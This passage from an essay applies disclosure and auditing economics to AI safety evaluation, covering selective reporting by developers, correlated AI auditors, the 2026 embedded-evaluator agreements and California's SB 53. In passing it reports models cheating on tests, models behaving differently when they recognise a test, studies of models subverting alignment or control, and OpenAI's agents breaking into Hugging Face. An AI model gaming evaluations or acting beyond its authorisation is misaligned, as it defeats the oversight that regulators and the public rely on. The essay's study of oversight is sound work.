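The developer must also have no reason to withhold a result other than a bad score. A developer may withhold details of a biology test because they could help an attacker, which makes its silence weaker evidence of a bad score. Milgrom notes a more demanding condition, that the buyer must be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know".

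Readers' limited time also gives developers a chance to report selectively. Milgrom finds that when a buyer can take in only some of the facts, the salesman may report just the most favourable ones. The buyer should assume that everything left out is no better than the worst fact reported. By this reasoning, if a developer ran fifty comparable tests and its launch document describes ten, the regulator should assume that the other forty went no better than the worst of the ten.

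### When outsiders don't know whether the developer ran the test

Company managers often withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that they could release without harming the business. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, tries to explain this with a model in which investors can't be sure that a silent manager has any information, so managers with bad news can pass for managers with no news.

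In the example with four scores, suppose the developer has a score only half the time. If developers with a 3 or a 4 publish, the silent ones either have a 1 or a 2 or have no score. The models without scores would average 2.5 if tested, so the regulator's estimate after silence is about 2.2. A developer with a 2 does better by keeping quiet, so the unravelling stops there.

For the running example, replace the imperfect test with a perfect one. The developer runs it with probability 0.9, publishes a good result and hides a bad one. If the model is dangerous, the developer is certain to be silent, because either it has no result or it is hiding one. If the model is safe, the developer is silent only when it hasn't run the test, which has a probability of 0.1. The likelihood ratio of silence is therefore 1 / 0.1 = 10, and the outsiders' probabilities of danger become

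Auditor: 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.10) ≈ 53%

Regulator: 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.60 × 0.10) ≈ 87%

The table repeats the calculation for other probabilities that the developer ran the test. It includes a customer who shares the developer's prior of 2% but has no inside information.

| Chance that the developer ran the test | Customer after silence | Auditor after silence | Regulator after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
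| 0% | 2% | 10% | 40% |
| 50% | 4% | 18% | 57% |
| 90% | 17% | 53% | 87% |
| 99% | 67% | 92% | 99% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Anyone can see that the developer has published nothing, so its silence can be common knowledge. How each party interprets the silence still depends on its prior, except in the bottom row. It also depends on the party's opinion of the developer's habits. If the auditor thinks there was a 50% chance of a test and the regulator thinks 99%, their estimates end up at 18% and 99%. That gap is about 80 points, up from 30 before the silence.

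At a 50% chance of testing, the customer is still below the 5% line and would accept deployment, so a developer that cared only about such customers could hide a bad result without losing them. A developer with a safe model that it never tested is worse off, because at a 90% chance of testing the auditor's estimate for that model rises from 10% to 53%, although the developer has hidden nothing. This gives developers some reason to run tests. A legal duty to report results would help outsiders only if someone could find out which tests developers had run.

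A developer can also hide a bad result by staying silent, because its tests might have been inconclusive. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives the example of a seller whose product test occasionally gives no clear answer. The seller reports a good result but keeps quiet about a bad one, and so passes for a seller whose test was inconclusive. AI tests give developers many chances to do the same. METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon ranged from 11 hours to over 270 depending on how METR scored cheating, so a developer with results like these could plausibly say they were inconclusive.

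### Do people assume the worst?

The calculations assume that outsiders treat silence with the right amount of suspicion. Laboratory evidence suggests that many people are too trusting. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran a simple game in which one player had private information and could reveal it to another. Informed players revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld was closely related to how they expected the other player to react, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many uninformed players were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback.

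In the example with the perfect test, an auditor that ignored the developer's silence would keep its estimate of the danger at 10% instead of raising it to 53%. An auditor that expected the developer to hide only half of its bad results would raise it to 38%. Both would underestimate the danger, and a developer that knew this would have more reason to stay silent.

AI regulators may not get the feedback that helps people learn. A regulator would discover that it had been too trusting only if it later found out what the developer's test had shown, and by then the developer may have replaced the model. An agency that dealt with the same few developers for years would have a better chance of learning than a player in a short game.

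### When the developer honestly disagrees

A developer that cares only about safety may still hide a result. In *Opinions as Incentives* (2009), Yeon-Koo Che and Navin Kartik studied an adviser who wants the same outcome as the decision-maker but has a different prior. The more the two disagree, the harder the adviser works to find evidence and the more of it the adviser conceals.

The imperfect test from the running example shows why. Suppose the regulator delays a release by one day for each percentage point in its estimate of the danger. If the model fails, the developer's estimate rises to 22%, so it sincerely thinks a 22-day delay is right. It knows that if it reported the fail, the regulator's estimate would be 90% and the delay 90 days. If the regulator thinks there was a 90% chance that the developer ran the test, and expects it to hide a fail, the regulator's estimate after silence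 is 77%. The developer therefore prefers silence, because a 77-day delay is closer to the 22 days it thinks is right.

The developer also has more reason to run the test than it would if it agreed with the regulator. With its prior of 2%, it expects a published result to lower the regulator's estimate from 40% to 22% on average, as calculated earlier. A developer that shared the regulator's prior would expect no change on average. Che and Kartik found that the benefit of this extra effort can outweigh the harm from concealment, so a decision-maker does best with an adviser who disagrees at least a little. For a regulator, this supports letting a confident developer do some of the testing, as long as someone else can learn the results.

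Now suppose that the developer must publish every result but can choose which tests to run. Ricardo Alonso and Odilon Câmara studied this kind of influence in *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors* (2016). In the following invented example, the developer and the regulator agree that the model has a 40% chance of being dangerous but disagree about the source of the danger.

| State of the model | Developer's prior | Regulator's prior |
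|---|---|---|
| Dangerous because of hacking | 30% | 10% |
| Dangerous because of biology | 10% | 30% |
| Safe | 60% | 60% |

The developer can afford one perfect test. If it tests for biological danger and finds none, the regulator's remaining fear is hacking, at 0.10 / 0.70, or 14%. If it finds biological danger, the regulator goes to 100%. The developer thinks a clean result is 90% likely, so it expects the regulator to end up on average at

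0.90 × 14% + 0.10 × 100% ≈ 23%

A clean hacking test would leave the regulator's probability of danger at 0.30 / 0.90, or 33%. The developer thinks a clean result is only 70% likely, so it expects the hacking test to leave that probability at about 53% on average. A developer that wants to reassure the regulator will test for biology, the danger it considers less likely.

The regulator expects either test to leave its estimate at 40% on average, so it isn't fooled. But the developer has avoided the test that it thinks is more likely to find something. If the two shared a prior, the developer couldn't expect either test to lower the regulator's estimate on average. Alonso and Câmara proved that, under fairly broad conditions, someone in the developer's position can gain from a well-chosen test for almost every pair of different priors. This is a reason for the regulator or an auditor to have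 a say in which tests the developer runs, even when the developer publishes all the results.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

An outside auditor can report what a developer would rather hide, unless the auditor has its own reasons to please the developer. The best evidence on how those reasons can affect audits, and how to change them, comes from factories.

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to hire auditors, who measure emissions and report them to the state regulator. As safeguards, auditors needed a certificate, could lose it for false reports, and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and hardly anyone checked the work.

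Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements. Plants, auditors and the regulator all agreed that the reports were unreliable, and the regulator's reviews of them were mostly a formality.

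Working with the regulator, the researchers took all 473 plants in two industrial regions that needed these audits, and randomly chose about half of them for a new system, which ran for two years. It had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
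- In the second year, the half of the auditors whose readings best matched these checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a plant's pollution as below the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to do this, which implies a rate of about 6%, and they reported 50% to 70% more pollution. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. Comparing each firm's audits under the two systems gave the same result, so the improvement did not come from using more honest firms.

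The plants then polluted less. Average emissions fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

Because the researchers introduced the changes together, they cannot say how much each contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. An auditor with a generous fixed fee could still take a bribe if nobody checked its readings. Checks alone would do little if auditors could still get more work by being known as lenient.

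### How far this carries over to AI

A regulator that distrusts an auditor because the developer pays its fees might trust it more if someone else paid. The change would have to be public, as it was in Gujarat, where everyone knew that each reading had a 20% chance of a second visit. If the developer and the regulator both know how the auditor earns its fee, each can also predict how far the other will trust the auditor's report.

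The Gujarat checks worked because a second team could measure the same pollutants at the same place with the same methods. A second AI evaluator could likewise rerun a test and catch a false score, but rerunning it would not reveal that the test measures the wrong thing. Back-checks therefore support the score claim much more than the validity claim. The factory audits had a similar validity problem, because plants knew their audit dates in advance and might have run more cleanly on those days. A model that recognises a test may also behave differently in it.

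Gujarat's regulator could also fine plants, close them or cut off their electricity, and Duflo and colleagues think plants cleaned up because they expected the regulator to receive more reliable reports. An AI developer that expects no penalty has less reason to respond to a truthful audit. Randomly assigning auditors would also be harder for AI. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, whereas few organisations can test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, and some of them specialise in a single danger.

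Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors. False reporting was routine before their experiment began, so a more honest profession would gain less from the same reforms.

### Auditors that miss the same faults

A back-check by a second team helps only if that team would notice what the first one missed. Evaluators increasingly use AI models to run tests and judge the answers, and two evaluators that use the same model may miss the same problems. An evaluator may even use the model it is evaluating, or a closely related one.

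Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, adapt a method that engineers use for backup systems that fail together. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the probabilities that each of two reviewers misses a fault, and let *ρ* be the correlation between their misses. The probability that both miss it is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The term before the plus sign is the answer for independent reviewers, and the rest is the effect of the correlation. If each reviewer misses 10% of faults, two independent reviewers will both miss the same fault 1% of the time. This rises to about 5% with a correlation of 0.44, and to 10% with a correlation of 1, where the second reviewer adds nothing.

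A related formula gives the number of independent reviewers that *n* correlated ones are worth:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a finding that nine AI judges from seven model families provided roughly as much information as two independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. At that level, even an unlimited number of judges would provide only as much information as about 2.3 independent ones. Those judges were scoring generated text, so the figure for audits could be quite different.

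We can apply the figure to the running example, where a second, independent pass would lower the regulator's estimate from 17.4% to 6.2%. If the auditors' misses have a correlation of 0.44, a dangerous model passes both tests about 18% of the time instead of 9%, and the second pass lowers the regulator's estimate only to about 12%. (This assumes that any false alarms about safe models are still independent.)

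Whether more auditors would reassure the regulator depends on why their misses are correlated. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's main model, reviewers share a component, such as the same AI model, that sometimes makes them all fail at once. In the running example, about 16% of dangerous models would then pass every auditor's test, and the regulator's probability of danger would never fall below 10%, however many auditors reported a pass. But the misses could also be correlated because some faults are harder to find than others, in which case more reviewers would keep helping, though slowly. Measurements on pairs of reviewers cannot distinguish these cases, so Ghanem and Al-Bander treat their model's floor, the failure rate that more reviewers cannot reduce, as an upper limit.

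Ghanem and Al-Bander also compare two ways of improving an audit. An outside firm that uses the same family of models as the system under audit finds and reports 8.9% of the faults that the system itself missed, in the worst case among four types of fault. The developer's own audit team, using different models and tools, and records that nobody can secretly alter, finds and reports 51.6%, or 30.6% if the different tools are assumed to help less. These percentages are calculated from values that Ghanem and Al-Bander chose, not from measurements of real audits, and they leave out any faults that human auditors find for themselves. But they show how a financially independent auditor could still add very little.

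Official guidance tends to overlook testers' reliance on shared models. A September 2026 UK government toolkit for managing public-sector AI risks recommends testing by people "independent from the AI project team". Ghanem and Al-Bander note that a team could meet this recommendation with testers whose tools run on the same family of models.

Using different tools doesn't guarantee that auditors' errors are independent. In a classic experiment, programmers separately wrote 27 versions of a program to the same specification, and the versions failed together far more often than expected by chance. Auditors who all work from the same list of dangers could likewise make the same mistakes.

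### Who pays AI evaluators

In most outside audits of algorithms, the audited organisation pays the auditor, as in Gujarat's old system, according to Ghanem and Al-Bander. Arrangements for frontier AI models are more mixed. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, compared eight developers in November 2025. Google DeepMind paid its outside evaluators for their time and did not name them. xAI said it had commissioned outside tests but did not name the testers either. OpenAI listed nine evaluators of GPT-5, including METR, the UK's AISI and the equivalent US government body. The institute found no mention of outside testing for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba.

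Government institutes don't need developers' fees, but they may still need developers' permission to test a model before its release. An evaluator that fears losing this access has a reason to be lenient even if the developer isn't paying it. Several developers could also review or redact what evaluators published, as discussed below.

The same evaluators often work for more than one company. Both AISI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5. Sharing evaluators makes results easier to compare, but a problem that one evaluator's methods miss could affect what everyone believes about both companies' models.

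*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes many evaluators as small organisations that can easily come to depend on money from the companies they assess. Philanthropists had helped to fund evaluators, but their support was unpredictable and too small. Evaluators may also have a financial interest in a developer because they own shares in one where they used to work, or hope for a job at one they are assessing.

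They propose a common fund to which each leading developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million per company at 2025 levels of spending. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the evaluators and pay them. Evaluators who worked with only one company would have to rotate after a set period and would have a protected channel for reporting interference.

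The fund would pay auditors centrally, as Gujarat did, and the audited company would no longer choose its auditor. Rotating auditors is a weaker safeguard, since 29% of audits in Gujarat were false even though the state already limited how long an auditor could stay with a plant. If Duflo and colleagues are right that the parts of their reform depend on one another, the fund should also pay for surprise re-tests of a random share of results. Ghanem and Al-Bander's argument implies that a different evaluator should run those re-tests, using different models and tools.

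## What do the embedded-evaluator agreements of 2026 let each party know?

Changing who pays an auditor removes one reason for leniency, but the auditor can still report only what it has seen and what the developer lets it publish. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with *embedded evaluators*, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access to its internal systems. The agreements let a few evaluators see much more than outsiders usually do. Some also let the evaluator announce that its report leaves something out, so everyone can know that there is a gap without knowing what was omitted. Regulators seem to gain less, because they mostly read the same published reports as everybody else.

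Both companies had promised something similar in September. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow AI progress and made embedded evaluators the first step of his plan. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then pledged to give outside evaluators "employee-like access" to his company.

### Anthropic's three tiers

On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. Anthropic said it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would therefore see the private information and publish evidence and conclusions about the risks.

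Six METR staff have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the team as they would with a colleague. Anthropic also says it will generally try to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

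Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories that it fixed in advance. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed.

Other evaluators get less access than METR, which is in the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and have publication rights similar to METR's. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic told Reuters that it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after this review.

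These terms were apparently hard to negotiate. Earlier the same week, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

Anthropic's tiers set out what an evaluator may see and publish, but they do not rate how much confidence its findings deserve. Miles Brundage and colleagues had proposed a scale for this in January 2026. Their four AI Assurance Levels run from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous checking that would hold up even if the developer tried to deceive the auditor. SecureBio's review of one chapter would sit near the bottom. METR's team is closer to continuous checking, but it relies on Anthropic's staff and systems for information, so access alone does not protect it from deception.

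### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16. It named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab) and Goodfire (a company that studies the inner workings of models). Each has its own subject and terms.

Apollo Research has the largest team whose size is public. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training gives models a reason to subvert attempts to align or control them, whether tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it occurs when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it.

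METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards a model for doing well. It can sample versions of the model from different points in the run, along with transcripts and monitoring records, and can set its own priorities within the access that OpenAI agrees to. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is less than METR requested in an October proposal.

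Transluce will spend six weeks, from early December, studying how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect problems such as deception. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms in unusual detail. Transluce's staff can use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI hasn't released, and read the models' raw reasoning. They can also see selected internal tests, many past transcripts, and documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce says this is "not comparable" to employee-like access.

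Goodfire will use its tools to monitor training runs and find faults in them. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some of what it learns, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this arrangement looks much like contract work.

OpenAI keeps some control over what the evaluators see and who takes part. It can withhold information from Apollo Research if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, and it chooses which employees Apollo may interview. Each member of Transluce's team needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can screen them for security problems, confidentiality problems and conflicts of interest.

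The table compares Anthropic's tiers with the terms that Apollo Research and Transluce have described.

| Evaluator | What it sees | What it may publish | What readers learn about gaps | What a regulator receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first tier (SecureBio) | Material for a narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves | Possibly nothing | The approved publication |
| Anthropic, second tier | More than the first tier | Its findings, after redactions | Whether it objects to the redactions | The published report |
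| Anthropic, third tier (METR) | Roughly what an internal risk team sees | Its findings, after redactions | Whether it objects to the redactions | The published report |
| OpenAI, Apollo Research | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | Two reports, after redactions | Which questions it couldn't assess, and how redactions affect its conclusions | The published reports |
| OpenAI, Transluce | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | Findings about released models, after redactions | Which requests OpenAI declined, and how this affected its conclusions | The published report |

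### What outsiders can infer from a gap

If a developer must approve publication, it can block an unfavorable report, and outsiders may not be able to tell whether a report was blocked or never written. The running example shows how much it matters whether the evaluator can announce that the developer refused approval.

Suppose everyone knows that an outside evaluator is running the test, and that the developer would approve a report of a pass but not of a fail. Suppose also that 20% of reviews go unpublished for an innocent reason, such as the evaluator running out of time. If a dangerous model fails the test with probability 0.70 and a safe one with probability 0.05, the probability that nothing is published is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.70 = 0.76 for a dangerous model and 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.24 for a safe one. The likelihood ratio of non-publication, dangerous to safe, is therefore about 3.2.

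If the evaluator can announce a refusal, outsiders can tell these cases apart, because an announced refusal must mean a fail and silence without an announcement must have an innocent cause. The table gives the resulting probabilities of danger for the regulator and for a customer who shares the developer's prior.

| What outsiders see | Customer | Regulator |
|---|---|---|
| A published pass | 0.6% | 17.4% |
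| Silence, when the evaluator can't announce a refusal | 6% | 68% |
| Silence, when the evaluator would have announced a refusal | 2% | 40% |
| An announced refusal | 22% | 90% |

An evaluator's right to announce that a developer refused publication can restore the unravelling that makes sellers disclose bad news. If everyone will treat a refusal as a fail, the developer gains nothing by refusing and might as well allow publication. Without that right, outsiders must guess how often reviews go unpublished for innocent reasons, and their guesses may differ.

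Redactions are harder to interpret because a developer also has honest reasons to make them. If the developer would remove the same passage as often from a report on a safe model as from one on a dangerous model, the redaction is no evidence of danger. But if it would remove key evidence from 50% of reports on safe models and 80% of those on dangerous ones, such a redaction would raise the regulator's estimate of the probability that the model is dangerous from 40% to 52%.

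Rules about acceptable redactions can bring those two percentages closer together. Anthropic's categories help because it chose them before METR had any findings. OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Outsiders can't check directly that OpenAI follows this rule, but Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

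An announced redaction makes it common knowledge that something is missing, but not what it is. An evaluator can narrow the regulator's uncertainty by saying whether the missing passage mattered, without revealing it. METR did this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had not redacted anything else important to its conclusions. This makes METR's opinion of the missing material common knowledge. A regulator still has to trust METR's judgement of what was important, and one with a higher prior for danger might have found a removed detail more worrying than METR did.

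Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Because the ban applies whatever Transluce finds, its silence on those models gives outsiders no reason to change their beliefs about them. The ban is less misleading than a right to block selected reports, but it withholds results on the models that outsiders know least about.

### What employees say in private

Apollo Research can't publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so publicly and explain how this limits the conclusions.

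Suppose an employee tells Apollo that OpenAI's monitoring missed several incidents. If Apollo had records of the incidents, it could publish the finding on its own authority. Without records, it must ask OpenAI to confirm the employee's statement. OpenAI's confirmation would be convincing, since the company has little reason to invent an embarrassing fact about itself. A regulator that distrusts OpenAI would be less convinced if the company confirmed a reassuring statement.

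A refusal is ambiguous, because the employee may have been mistaken. If half of such statements are true, a reader who expects OpenAI to decline to attest to all the false ones and half of the true ones would put the chance that a declined statement is true at one in three. A regulator that expects OpenAI to decline every statement would put the chance at one in two. If Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined to attest to something, neither reader will know how serious the matter is.

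The rule protects OpenAI from having to answer for gossip or misunderstandings. The larger problem may be that Apollo won't hear some things at all. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee with a complaint about a manager's decision might therefore keep quiet. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff.

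### Who sees the unredacted findings

Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which oversees the company's safety decisions. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to the committee. The published terms don't provide for giving the findings to a government. Reuters and Clubic don't mention such a provision either in their accounts of Anthropic's arrangement, in which METR reports to the public.

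Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, according to Clubic, though it admits that the parallel isn't perfect. One difference is that bank examiners work for the regulator, so they can tell it in full about a problem that the bank wants to keep confidential. An embedded evaluator may be limited to telling the regulator what it tells everyone else.

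A redaction can hide a fact that would change the regulator's decision. In an earlier example, the model had failed a second test that the developer ran in private, and the regulator would have turned against deployment if it had seen the result. An embedded evaluator would probably find such a result. If a redaction removed it, the regulator would learn at most that something was missing and that the evaluator thought it important. The regulator would then need its own power to demand the missing result.

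What embedded evaluators learn may not reach the rest of their own organisation. Clubic reports that METR's team at Anthropic works separately from the rest of METR, and that METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work. This protects Anthropic's secrets, since METR also works with its competitors. But it means that only six people at METR may know what the team finds, and they can't freely ask colleagues whether OpenAI has the same problems.

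### How METR has used its access

METR reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports before it began working in the company's offices. These reviews show what an evaluator can add to a developer's own account when it has private information and is free to disagree.

In October 2025, METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models. It compared the public version with the private one and found that the redactions were justified on balance and that the public version accurately showed where they were. Readers who trusted METR could then be fairly confident that Anthropic had not removed anything without marking it.

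In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic revised the report during the review, so METR published two versions, one for the report of February 11 and one for a document it received on March 3, and listed the differences between them. It promised another update if the final public text changed in a way that affected its opinions. Readers could therefore tell which text METR had assessed. METR also tried to mark each place where its conclusions relied on evidence that wasn't public, and commented on whether it agreed with Anthropic's stated reasons for redactions.

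In May 2026, METR (2026) judged that the section of Anthropic's February risk report on whether its models might automate AI research did not adequately support its own conclusion. Anthropic's case relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff about their use of the model. METR objected to the sample size, the wording and detail of the questions, and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it. Anthropic made changes, but METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* kept the objection.

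METR could accept the score claim, that the survey took place and the staff gave those answers. It rejected the validity claim because it thought the answers gave little evidence about the overall risk, but it did not say the risk was high. A regulator that was already worried could cite the review as a reason for caution, while a developer with a low prior on the risk could reply that a weak argument may still have a true conclusion.

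A published dissent can also make an auditor's later approval more believable. In an earlier example, a regulator doubted a reported pass because it feared that the auditor would misreport a fail half the time. Suppose the regulator feared this because it saw an even chance that the auditor always reports what the developer wants. A public dissent would rule this out, and the regulator could then believe the next reported pass. A real auditor might be only partly captive, disagreeing about small matters while giving way on large ones. But METR's objection concerned the section's central conclusion, and Anthropic later gave METR more access.

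Access to private information also affected public debate. NPR reported that METR's November assessment of how Anthropic uses AI to speed up model development had raised concern about how close developers are to automating that work, and had led some people to call for new regulation.

### Narrow access and small teams

OpenAI's agreements have been criticised mostly for falling short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow access and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where they might learn about problems nobody had thought to mention. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, argues that a truly independent investigation would not let OpenAI decide so much of what the assessors examine, or set different terms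 for each of them.

Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said that assessors would have deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. It also said that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) had made the same point about standards in September, and added that nobody had settled how to fund the work.

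Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements because nobody forced OpenAI to make them, and he thinks it chose credible partners. But he objects that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between the US government and AI companies, without mentioning Altman's stronger promise. He reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

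Anthropic's critics have focused on the size of METR's team. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs as saying that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and notes that large banks have teams of resident examiners whose methods draw on decades of experience. Others quoted in the article were more positive, including John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, who hoped the arrangement would become standard. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* mentions critics who think only state regulation would be enough and who fear conflicts of interest like those in accounting, although METR takes no money from AI companies.

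A calculation shows why Krell's point matters. Suppose a dangerous model leaves signs of trouble in five of the relevant records, a safe model leaves none, and the evaluators read a random tenth of the records. They would miss all five with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so a report that they found nothing would lower the regulator's estimate that the model is dangerous only from 40% to 28%. If the signs were in 20 records, the chance of missing them all would fall to 12%, and the same report would lower the estimate to 7.5%. A small team can therefore provide good evidence against widespread problems but much weaker evidence against rare ones.

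The calculation assumes that the evaluators choose the records at random and recognise problems when they see them. The first assumption is unsafe if the developer chooses which records or employees they see. The second is doubtful when there is too much to read. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated, spending six days on site in total. Mother Jones reports that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

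Accenture, a consulting company, is also starting to evaluate Anthropic's models. It and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity, which could pay for much larger teams. OpenAI and Transluce plan to follow their six-week pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027 that involves broader and deeper access, but they have not settled the details.

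## What do disclosure rules put before regulators, and what before everyone?

An embedded evaluator may tell a regulator only what it tells the public, but a law can make the developer tell the regulator more. Under most disclosure rules for *frontier models* (the most capable ones), developers publish summaries of their safety work and send some further information to a public authority in confidence. The published summaries can become common knowledge, but the confidential information usually can't, even among regulators, because an authority that holds a report often doesn't know whether any other authority has it.

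### California's SB 53

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its requirements apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Of three similar state laws, it is the only one in force as of December 2026. New York's and Illinois's begin to apply in January 2027.

A large developer must publish and follow a framework describing how it tests for catastrophic risks and what it does about them. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in one of a few specified ways. These include a model helping someone make a biological weapon and a model escaping its developer's control. With each new model, the developer must also publish a summary of its assessments of these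 risks, their results, and how far it involved outside evaluators.

These two duties make it harder to hide a bad result by staying silent. Suppose a developer's framework promises a particular hacking test before every release, and the report on a new model doesn't mention it. Everyone can then see that the developer either skipped the test or left out the result. This works only if the framework is specific, but each developer writes its own and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

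The developer may redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must say what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. Readers will usually know that something was removed, but the law doesn't require an independent evaluator to tell them whether the omission matters.

The public reports cover only models that the developer makes available to others. For models it uses internally, the developer sends a summary of its risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. It must also tell the office about any "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The state's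 public records law doesn't apply to any of these documents. Instead, the Legislature and the Governor will get an annual report of anonymised, combined information about incidents, with the first report due on January 1, 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

Employees who work on these risks can tell the state's Attorney General or a federal authority if they have good reason to believe that the developer is creating a serious danger or breaking the law. The developer may not prevent or punish such reports. The regulator may then know about a problem without the developer knowing that it knows.

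SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable ones made in good faith. This ban gives some support to the score claim, but the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company that has to pay it. The ban does little to support the validity claim, since a developer can truthfully report the score from a bad test.

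### Illinois, New York and the European Union

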